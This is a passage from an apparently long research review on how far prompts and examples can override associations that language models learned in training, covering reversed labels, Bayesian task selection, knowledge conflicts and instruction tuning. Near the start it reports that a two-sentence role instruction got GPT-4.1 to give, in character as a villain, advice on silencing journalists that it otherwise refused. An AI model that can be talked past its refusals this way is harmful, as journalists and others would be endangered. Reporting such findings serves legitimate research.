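It is less clear how deeply examples change a model. A reader who tried the experiment found that the model often remarked on the kind of person the answers seemed to describe. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that the effect of examples is "largely role-play". Their later tests support this. In *Personascope: Measuring How Deeply LLMs Adopt Personas*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 examples that led it to introduce itself as a fictional villain, but it still refused to advise a leader on silencing journalists. When a two-sentence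 instruction told it to be the same villain, it gave the advice in character. On measures of identity, that instruction matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, barely changed when given examples. These results suggest that an instruction can rival training in some models, though most of the comparisons rest on only eight samples per question.

### What the view must still show

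A model can speak as someone else without treating that person's beliefs as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal vectors. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and applied the probes to statements those figures would have believed, such as the claim that light waves travel through an aether. Instructions and biographical facts changed what the models said but had little effect on how true the probes rated the statements. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character had little more effect, so some weight updates also leave these ratings mostly unchanged.

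That result counts only partly against the view. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting how plausible a sentence is. Also, a model need not lose track of modern physics to play Darwin well, because role-play is a request to pretend. It differs in this way from a document that gives the model a correction to accept.

It is unclear whether the context created anything new in these experiments. A model can follow reversed labels by judging each review as it learned to and then swapping the two words. The shift in identity may likewise have needed a character the model already knew. When Berczi and colleagues replaced the biographical facts with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, as many as 90 examples produced essentially no change of identity. They suggest that the effect requires a coherent character that is well represented in the training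 data.

The experiment with the explicitly described grid comes closest to answering this question. The prompt gave the Gemini models arbitrary positions that no training text could have supplied, and the models used them in a task that required reasoning about those positions. But nothing the models had learned contradicted the positions. To test whether a model can still use a stated association when a strong learned one competes with it, a prompt could assign new places to the days of the week and then ask for the day two places after Monday.

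## The view that context only selects among what was learned

On the view that context only selects, a model that follows reversed labels in its prompt has learned nothing new. During training it already learned every task it can perform, including labeling positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, and the examples only show it which task to perform.

The most precise version of this view comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as shifting belief between hypotheses. In this version, the model behaves as if it held a large collection of possible tasks, each with a prior weight that roughly reflects how common the task was in the training text. The prompt raises the weights of the tasks that fit it best.

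### Reweighting possible tasks

Let $\tau$ stand for a task and $x_{<n}$ for the tokens so far. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each task by the probability that the task would have produced those tokens:

$$P(\tau\mid x_{<n}) \propto P(x_{<n}\mid\tau)\,P(\tau)$$

The result is the posterior weight. The prediction for the next token is then an average of what each task would predict, in proportion to the posterior weights:

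$$P(x_n\mid x_{<n}) = \sum_\tau P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})$$

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, by Genewein and colleagues, explains why training could produce this rule in a language model even though nobody programs it in. Suppose that each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen task and that the network is penalized for giving the next token a low probability. The task isn't labeled, so the network's best strategy is to infer how likely each task is from the tokens so far and average the tasks' predictions using those probabilities as weights. Language models learn from text with a vast and unknown mix of sources, so they should approach this ideal as they improve, although limited data and imperfect training may keep them from reaching it.

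The film reviews make a simple example. Suppose the model considers only two hypotheses, ordinary labels and reversed labels, and expects 5% of labels to be mistakes under either one. A favorable review with the label "negative" then has a probability of 0.95 if labels are reversed and 0.05 if they are ordinary. Each such example makes reversal 19 times more likely relative to ordinary labeling. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against reversal, the odds in its favor after $n$ reversed examples are

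$$\frac{19^n}{1{,}000}$$

Two examples give 0.36, which still favors ordinary labels, but three give about 6.9. With prior odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against, it takes five. The model's probability of giving the next review the reversed label changes like this:

| Reversed examples | Prior odds 1,000 to 1 against | Prior odds 1,000,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 5% |
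| 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 94% | 15% |
| 5 | 95% | 69% |

Making the prior a thousand times stronger delays the change by only two or three examples. But a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero however many examples are added, because zero times 19 is zero. So if the Bayesian account is right, context can overturn even a very strong association, but it can't get a model to perform a task that isn't in the collection it learned.

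The same arithmetic helps explain an older result, which some researchers took as a sign that models hardly learn from labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the labels in a prompt with random ones barely lowered performance on a range of tasks. The examples still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. With two labels, about half the random ones are right. Each right label divides the odds of reversal by 19 and each wrong one multiplies them by 19, so the effects roughly cancel and the answer depends on the prior. Random labels don't consistently support an alternative to what the model learned, so this result doesn't show whether consistent examples could override it.

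### What an ideal predictor can't be prompted to do

Genewein and colleagues ask when a prompt could make a pretrained model predict as well as the best possible predictor for a given target. They show that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, such a prompt always exists if the target is a single task with nonzero prior probability and the prompt can be long enough. They also identify two kinds of target for which such a prompt may not exist.

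Prompting can fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose a model trains on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Now suppose the target sequences come from only two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%. After five heads in a row, the best prediction is very close to 80%, because the 20% coin would very rarely produce that run. The pretrained model predicts 6/7, or 86%. Putting three heads and three tails in front as a prompt doesn't help, because the model then predicts 9/13, or 69%. Additional flips can concentrate the model's distribution over the chance of heads around one value, but they can't concentrate it on two separate values and rule out everything in between.

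Genewein and colleagues confirmed this with a small transformer and with an LSTM, an older kind of network. When the target was one coin with a 20% chance of heads, a soft prompt of six vectors reached the ideal, but none of the 64 possible hard prompts of that length did. No prompt of either kind reached the ideal for the two-coin target, even when the soft prompts were longer. Full fine-tuning reached it, and so did a low-rank adapter on the transformer.

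The other difficult target is a task that requires behavior unlike anything in pretraining. A coin with a 37.2% chance of heads wouldn't count as new just because that exact value never came up, since the model has learned about coins in general. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as new for a frontier model, because nobody knows all the tasks its pretraining covered. They also describe exceptions to both limits. For example, an idealized predictor that gives some weight to every computable pattern could be prompted to approximate any computable target, although the prompt might need to be extremely long.

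### Signs of selection in language models

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested full-size language models on coin flips and found that the models broadly update as Bayes' rule prescribes. The models often started with biased expectations about the coin, which accounted for most of their departures from the rule. Flips in the context also influenced the models more than explicit instructions about the coin's bias did.

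Evidence also suggests that models judge first and choose the label word afterwards. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts labelled the examples "true" and "false", and others used an unrelated pair, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The researchers took the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt that it was about to answer with "true" and inserted that state into a run in which the model was about to answer "dog". At certain layers, around 18 to 20 in Gemma-7B, this usually changed the answer to "cat". The inserted state therefore carried the judgment, and the later layers translated it into the prompt's labels. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

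If models only select among what they learned in training, they should fail when the examples in the context follow an unfamiliar rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on examples of one kind of mathematical function and then tested them on another. A model that had seen only linear functions treated examples of a quadratic function as linear, with about the same error as a linear model fitted to those examples. In a related experiment, models learned to use labels that had never appeared in training, and did so better when their training labels had been more varied. But they succeeded only if the rule connecting inputs to labels was of a familiar kind.

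Wang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B a new task, sorting words into ten groups by a random linear function of their embeddings. It did little better than guessing, but much better when it could copy the answer from an earlier example. The largest Codex model clearly beat guessing in the earlier test with lists of numbers, so this result doesn't show that linear rules in general are beyond language models.

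### Results that strain the Bayesian account

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, argues that models don't infer tasks in this way. Liu gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. At most 12% of the answers were right, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. A Bayesian predictor could make the same mistake by concluding that the task is to always answer "cat". Liu therefore tried a mix of five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", which shouldn't suggest any particular concept. The models still gave the nonsense words 42% to 67% of the total probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

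This counts against a version of the view in which every task is a meaningful concept, but a model may also have learned the simple task of answering with one of the labels already used. The low probability of "dog" is also weaker evidence than it appears. In Liu's version with four animals, the right word had a probability of at most about 0.2% even without examples, so the nonsense labels may have failed to raise that probability rather than lowered it.

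The order of the examples is harder to explain. One correct example among eight raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. In the film-review calculation, order makes no difference, because multiplying and dividing by 19 gives the same result in any order. Researchers could account for the effect by adding hypotheses in which the task changes partway through the prompt, so that recent examples count for more. But if they can add hypotheses after seeing the results, the account can fit almost anything. Coin flips are a fairer test because the ideal prediction is known in advance.

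### Semantic anchors

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* makes the strongest claim for a limit in practice: that a few examples can't redefine label words in models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The study covers eight such models and eight datasets, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech. Each prompt contained up to eight examples, with either correct or systematically changed labels. The study uses three measures of alignment:

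- Truth alignment is ordinary accuracy.
- Prior alignment is the share of answers that match what the model says without examples.
- Prompt alignment is the share of answers that match the labeling in the examples.

The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and dataset. This rate counts the answers that match both the true label and the changed label. The two labels always differ, so no answer can match both, and even a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score zero. The result is therefore no evidence on whether small models can flip their labels.

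Prompt alignment does measure this. For film reviews, which have only two labels, it is whatever accuracy leaves over:

| Model | 1 reversed example | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (base) | 22% | 17% | 34% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 22% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 12% | 15% | 18% |

These models got only 6% to 9% of reviews wrong with eight correct examples, so the reversed examples clearly had an effect. LLaMA-3.1-8B followed the reversed examples more than half the time. All four models followed them most often when given eight, the largest number in the study, so there is no sign yet of a limit.

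The study also concludes that correct examples merely refine what a model would have answered without them. This fits the film reviews, where LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same answer about 90% of the time when given eight correct examples. It fits less well for judging whether two questions are paraphrases, where accuracy rose from 41% to 78% and only 35% of the answers stayed the same.

### Frequencies that examples only partly correct

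A model can also have a prior about how often each answer should appear. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, tested whether examples can correct it. They gave two models with 7 billion parameters up to 100 records from a table of card transactions, census data or bank customers, and had them generate 10,000 new ones. They then compared how often each value appeared in the real and generated tables, using the total variation distance:

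$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

This distance is the share of generated records that would need a different value for the frequencies to match. The first ten examples reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average distance for numerical columns from between 0.44 and 0.55 to about 0.2. Columns with many categories improved much less. The month column in the bank table has only 12 possible values, all listed in the prompt, but its distance was still 0.38 with 100 examples. Copying the frequencies in a random sample of 100 records would have given a distance of about 0.12 to 0.14 for columns with about this many values.

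Fraud, the rarest category, was the hardest to reproduce. It made up 0.58% of the real card transactions, and the prompt stated this rate, so 10,000 generated records should have included about 58 cases. Neither model generated any, no matter how many examples it was given. Pelusi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with low-rank adapters on a tenth of each table. This cut its average distance for categorical columns to between a quarter and a sixth of the distance with 100 examples, but the model still generated only about nine fraud cases per 10,000 records.

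"Lock-in" is too strong a term here, because the examples did help. In the census table, 100 examples reduced Qwen's average distance for categorical columns from 0.52 to 0.15. The comparison with training is also uneven, since the adapters were trained on at least 1,116 records. Pelusi and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as the influence of pretraining, but both models had also been instruction-tuned, which may have made their output less varied. They suggest testing base models to separate the two effects.

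### Whether small models reveal a limit in principle

A small model may fail to follow reversed labels because its collection of tasks doesn't include reversal, or because it learns too little from each example. A strong prior alone wouldn't explain the failure. If each example favored reversal by 19 to 1, the 32 reversed examples in the earlier film-review tests would overcome prior odds of more than $10^{40}$ to 1 against it, yet small models still mostly kept to the ordinary labels.

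Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide evidence that small models do use the examples, but too weakly. They gave four Qwen3 base models 12 labeled sentences, using label words such as "animal" and "food" either normally or swapped. In both cases they measured the margin in favor of the answer that the examples called for. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the examples, and half their difference is the part that follows the meaning of the label words. With swapped labels, the second part counts against the first:

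| Model size | Part that follows the examples | Part that follows word meaning | Margin with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The examples shifted the smallest model's margin by about as much as the meanings of the words did, even though its answers look undecided. Both influences grow with model size, and the influence of the examples grows faster. Gao and Gao also found attention heads that reduce the influence of word meaning, and their combined effect more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest. In this family of models, then, the failure to follow swapped labels came from the relative strength of these two influences rather than a fixed inability to follow them. The trend fits the result in *Larger language models do in-context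 learning differently* that a large OpenAI model followed reversed labels in most cases.

Greater model size may not help with every kind of association. *LECAT* (2026) tested associations that Pythia and OLMo 3 models had learned about categories, such as that airplanes are fast. Models of every size had difficulty adjusting when the context weakened or contradicted these associations.

Even if context can only select among learned tasks, it can still produce associations that no training text contained, because some of those tasks take their details from the context. A model that has learned to use words as a document defines them can do so with any definition, including one that pairs "doctor" with "forest". Similarly, the models that Wang and colleagues trained on varied labels could use labels they had never seen, but only when the rule was of a familiar kind.

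## The view that the outcome depends on the case

Researchers have reported very different rates at which models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, by Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, compares a 2021 study in which models kept their memorized answer about 47% of the time with a 2023 study in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that these results are compatible because the studies tested models in different situations. If that is right, there is no general answer to whether context overrides learned associations, and researchers need to find out which features of a case determine the outcome.

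### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automatically created conflicts between a passage and a model's learned associations by swapping the answer in the passage for another name. For example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. When they asked who the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany". Most of their tests used T5, an older Google model that they had fine-tuned to answer questions using a retrieved passage.

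The figure of 47% is Jeripity Venkata's summary, and the results behind it varied a lot. Longpre and colleagues measured a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the swapped one. For one T5 model, the ratio ranged from 1.5% on questions whose answers had not appeared in its fine-tuning data to 29.5% on the questions it had trained on. On familiar questions it rose with model size, to 50% or more for the largest model. The ratio also ignores all other answers, which were common. If 100 conflicts produce 20 original answers, 50 swapped ones and 30 others, the memorization ratio is 29%, but the context-following rate is only 50%.

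In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that models too easily reject a passage made false by swapping one name for another. For example, a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and puts the Washington Monument there still contains strong clues that the capital is Washington. They therefore had ChatGPT write passages from scratch to support a false answer. One passage called Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentioned an official website and a royal palace. To make sure each model had a firm answer to override, they also dropped cases in which the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation for it.

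With these passages, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% on PopQA, a large set of questions about people, places and creative works. This matches the figure of 96%. The ratio was higher for other models, at 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2, and it reached 44.9% for one small model on true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The same models often kept their memorized answers when given passages with swapped names, so newer models alone don't explain the contrast with the 2021 study.

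Fluency can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) contradicted facts that Llama-3-70B had learned, using either one sentence or a paragraph with supporting evidence. On one set of questions, the model gave the false answer 55% of the time after the single sentence and only 30% after the paragraph. The content of the claim mattered even more. The model gave the false answer 65% of the time when it was the same kind of thing as the true answer, but 20% of the time when it came from a different category. A paragraph that argues at length for an absurd claim may add more material that conflicts with what the model learned.

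The gap between swapped-name and fluent passages may also be smaller in some newer models. According to *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to the context's answer than to the memorized one in 88% of swapped-name conflicts and 98% of fluent ones.

### Evidence on both sides

A model that accepts a lone false passage may reject it when another passage supports its memory. Xie and colleagues varied how many of the passages in the prompt agreed with the model's own answer, and measured how often it kept that answer:

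| Passages that agree with the model | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The label fits GPT-4, which kept its own answer half the time even when two of the three passages opposed it. It fits ChatGPT less well, since ChatGPT chose its own answer slightly less than half the time when given one passage on each side. The order of the passages also strongly affected some models. PaLM 2 kept its answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% of the time when the opposing passage came first.

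More contrary evidence doesn't always stop a model from giving the answer it learned in training. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory after the researchers altered every document the model received.

### Five models and one false sentence

Jeripity Venkata tested how the situation matters by keeping the false statement the same and changing what surrounded it. The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program drew a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and put it in a plain sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's V3.

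In the simplest condition, the prompt contained the false sentence followed by the question. In another, the prompt also included the answer the model had given earlier without a document. The third was a two-turn conversation in which the model's earlier answer appeared as its own reply, and the user then wrote that a new source contradicted it. Finally, on 100 of the questions, the prompt instructed the model either to rely only on the document or to use its own knowledge instead. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

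| Model | Sentence alone | Told of its earlier answer | After its own reply | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The instruction about which source to use had by far the largest effect. All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to rely only on it, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. These rates exclude replies that gave neither answer, which made up about half of Gemini's. If all 100 questions are counted, the 6% to 71% range becomes 5% to 63%. The instruction to use their own knowledge also warned the models that the document might contain errors, so some of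 the effect may come from the warning.

A single rate can mislead because it may depend on the prompt's instructions. Gemini followed the false sentence almost as often after stating its own answer as before, but it mostly stopped when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. Its usual deference therefore seems to be a default that instructions can change rather than an inability to resist.

The models also followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known, mainly after they had already answered. Claude followed it in 95.3% of cases about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of cases about the most-viewed. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%. Across the five models, each roughly 2.7-fold increase in page views (one unit of log page views) cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%. The number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, a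 rough measure of how settled the facts are, made no difference. It might matter more for facts that change, such as who holds an office, but PopQA contains few of these.

Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often contradicted no correct memory. But whether a model had answered correctly made little difference, except for Llama. When the prompt included its earlier answer, Claude followed the false sentence in 93.2% of cases where that answer was right and 95.4% of cases where it was wrong. For Llama, the figures were 56.6% and 83.0%.

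Jeripity Venkata identifies another confound in that some of the randomly drawn answers were impossible. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the politician Rand Paul, and another named a man who died decades before *Breaking Bad* was made as its director. A model is more likely to detect such errors when it has learned more about the subject, so some of the resistance on famous subjects may reflect the impossible answers rather than strong learned associations. Llama rejected the lone sentence in 60 cases, a minority of which had impossible answers. After Jeripity Venkata removed all 60, the effect of popularity in the two-turn condition was weaker but still statistically significant.

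The two-turn condition also changes more than one thing, because it puts the model's answer on record and states that the new source disagrees. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between the 2021 and 2023 results to the coherence of the evidence, but the experiment never varied coherence. A single bare sentence was enough for 99.1% of Claude's answers, so capable models may not need a persuasive passage.

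### When the task calls for memory

Following the document helps only if the task calls for it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested the same conflicts between a passage and a model's memory in several tasks, including copying a sentence from the passage, answering from the passage alone, and answering from memory with the passage as a distraction. For each question, they first established which answer the model consistently preferred. They then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If the model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible alternative was the planet's gravity and an absurd one was a dance party.

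Conflict hardly affected copying, but it hurt performance when the task called for memory. GPT-5.2 chose its own earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage gave an absurd contradiction, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Part of this drop may be reasonable, because the questions came from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable. A model that switches to the passage's answer has failed to follow the instruction, but its answer isn't necessarily false. This may help explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where the competing answer was a randomly drawn name in a single sentence.

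The opposite failure also occurred. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the passage absurdly contradicted the model's view than when it agreed. Adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's view raised accuracy when the model was supposed to follow the passage and lowered it when it wasn't. Repeating the passage until the text was just as long worked about as well or better on the passage-only task, and lowered the accuracy of answers from memory less.

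A model's memory can also distort how it grades other models' answers. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o graded an answer about toothache against a reference answer that said home treatment is possible. The answer matched the reference but also repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other.

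It may be possible to adjust this trade-off without changing the weights. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) shifted answers between context and memory by moving the model's internal state along a single direction. A direction they found using simple factual conflicts also worked in tasks with retrieved documents, stored memories and written rules. This suggests that models have a general tendency to rely on outside information, in addition to what they have learned about a particular fact.

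### What instruction tuning does to context-following

Training can change that tendency. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning made models follow context more at first, then less. One might expect only an increase, since users often supply the context themselves. As Llama2-7B was tuned, the share of questions about invented world events that it answered from the passage rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The pattern also appeared in Mistral and Pythia models and with three different sets of training data.

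The model's return to learned associations wasn't limited to questions about facts. In one test, the model had to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The familiar ending, "fonder", became more likely again as training continued.

Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to examples in which the context repeats what the model already knows. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument Emmy played, the model needs the passage. If the passage is about Einstein, it can answer from memory. They analyze a simplified transformer with one layer, which reads a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The scores for the possible answers are

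$$\sigma_c\,v(c) + \sigma_s\,v(s) + \sigma_r\,v(r)$$

where each $\sigma$ is the attention on a token and each $v$ is the set of scores that the token contributes. Early in tuning, the model makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them increases $\sigma_c$. Once it handles those well, most of the remaining error comes from examples like Einstein's, where the subject is the better clue, and training shifts attention back to $\sigma_s$. At that point a prompt that gives "Chiang Mai" as the capital of Thailand has less influence than before.

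The results of filtering the training data support this account. The decline continued when the researchers removed examples about countries and capitals, or kept only examples that came with a context. But it almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context. Other remedies worked less well. Adding passages with swapped names helped on similar tests but not on the altered sayings, and with one dataset it cut accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension from 76% to 62%.

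The makeup of the training data could generally be part of the problem. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets depended on context supplied by the user. Marking those examples with a special token during training, and using the token again afterward, made models pay more attention to the context.

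Pandere and colleagues compared existing models before and after instruction tuning. They presented each false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either in one short sentence or in a coherent passage that also said he had joined the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the claim.

| Model | Terse, before tuning | Terse, after tuning | Coherent, before tuning | Coherent, after tuning |
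|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models far more likely to reject a terse falsehood, but only slightly more likely to reject a well-written one. Pandere and colleagues regard rejecting the terse claim as the calibrated response, but caution that the same skepticism could make a model ignore a true correction that is too brief.

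These results don't apply directly to chat assistants. The models were small, and the researchers gave them raw text to continue, without chat formatting. The terse prompt also ended by repeating the start of the false sentence, so a model could complete it by copying the rest. Some of the drop after tuning may therefore have occurred because the models copied less, rather than because they judged the claim better.

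### Copying an example or applying a rule

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying and understanding lead to different answers. Each prompt invents endings for made-up words. In one example, "-il" means small and "-or" means big, while "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the last one with a new word, "wug":

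| | One | Many |
|---|---|---|
| Small | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| Big | zud-or-um | ? |

A model that applies the definitions outputs "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example, a single big thing, outputs "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

Of 17 models, six gave the copied form at least 70% of the combined probability of the two answers, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters applied the rule. Copying and applying the rule often produce the same answer in ordinary tests, so a model can have a high context-following rate without having used the definitions.

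Versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in training show the ability developing in stages. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the number requested in the question ("many") began to affect the answer more than the ending in the closest example did. The model first scored above chance on a four-way choice at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could reliably write the right form without being given options only after about 3.6 trillion.

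Yang and colleagues then looked for training data that would produce the change faster. They continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that copied, but replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them. Within 50 million tokens, the share of probability on the copied answer fell from 82% to nearly zero. A billion tokens of training with natural passages that merely contained definitions didn't have this effect. In a smaller model, suppressing the attention heads that favored copying didn't produce the right form either. The model seems to need training in answering questions from definitions.

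The model learned a narrow skill. A different set of exercises, which defined labels, terms or rules and then asked about them, improved the same model's accuracy with made-up labels by up to 17.6 percentage points. These exercises also improved accuracy when labels had swapped meanings, much like the reversed film-review labels, but didn't help at all with the word endings. How well context can override an association therefore depends partly on whether the model practiced that kind of override in training, and a relatively small amount of practice can be enough.

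### When rejecting a document is good judgment

Most of these experiments count a model as following context when it accepts something false, so a high rate isn't necessarily good. A sensible reader would weigh a document's reliability against the strength of what they already know. Suppose that documents are right 95% of the time, and that a wrong one is equally likely to name any of 100 other answers. If the old answer is right, the chance that a document names one particular alternative is then 0.05/100. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the new answer is right rather than the old one:

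$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid\text{document})}{P(\text{old}\mid\text{document})} = \frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05/100}$$

The last factor is 1,900, so a single document is strong evidence. Still, a reader who is 99% sure that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and gives London a chance of one in 10,000, should stay with Warsaw at odds of about five to one. A reader who is only 40% sure who directed an obscure film, and gives the name in the document a chance of one in 200, should switch at odds of about 24 to one. By this standard, models should resist more on famous subjects, as they do. Their near-total acceptance of a lone false sentence about those subjects looks more like a weakness, unless they take the sentence as a premise the user wants them to adopt.

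Whether a model should follow a document depends on the request. If a user asks what the document says, the model fails if it corrects the document, even if the correction is true. It also fails if it repeats the document when the user wants an answer from the model's training. When the prompt doesn't say which source to use, as in many of these tests, either behavior can be reasonable.

If a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" within a document, a model has no good reason to reject the definition, because it sets how the document uses the word and makes no claim about the world. A model that resists the definition is failing to use the context, although resisting a false statement about a country's capital can be good judgment.

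## Whether the old association stays active

Even when a model follows the glossary and answers "forest", the ordinary meaning of "doctor" may still influence the answer. How much influence to expect depends on which of the three views is right. If context can override a learned association, a clear definition should leave very little. If context only selects among learned associations, the old one remains available and may still interfere with the definition. If the outcome depends on the case, the influence should vary with the words and with how the prompt introduces them.

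### The doctor example in full

Wang measures the old association's influence with a test modeled on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a printed word. They are slower when the word names a different color, even though they usually get the answer right.

The test compares the conflict prompt, which redefines "doctor", with neutral prompts that redefine a word such as "class" instead. The two candidate answers stay the same, so a general preference for the word "forest" or "hospital" can't explain a difference between the prompts. Writing $S(x)$ for the margin in a prompt $x$, the interference is the average margin over several neutral words $n$ minus the margin in the conflict prompt:

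$$\Delta = \text{average}_n\,[S(x_{\text{neutral},n})] - S(x_{\text{conflict}})$$

In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the margin is 8.03 nats (natural-log units) when the defined word is "doctor" and averages 16.64 over six neutral words, so the interference is 8.61 nats. "Forest" is about 3,100 times as likely as "hospital" when the defined word is "doctor", and about 17 million times as likely when it is neutral. The old association cuts the odds by a factor of about 5,500, but the model still strongly favors the answer that fits the definition.

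The example is extreme, since the same model's average interference is 2.56 nats. Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four wordings, on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Average interference was positive in all 11, from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, so it typically cut the odds by a factor of 4 to 15. But in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, 39% of the prompts showed no interference or a slight benefit from the familiar word.

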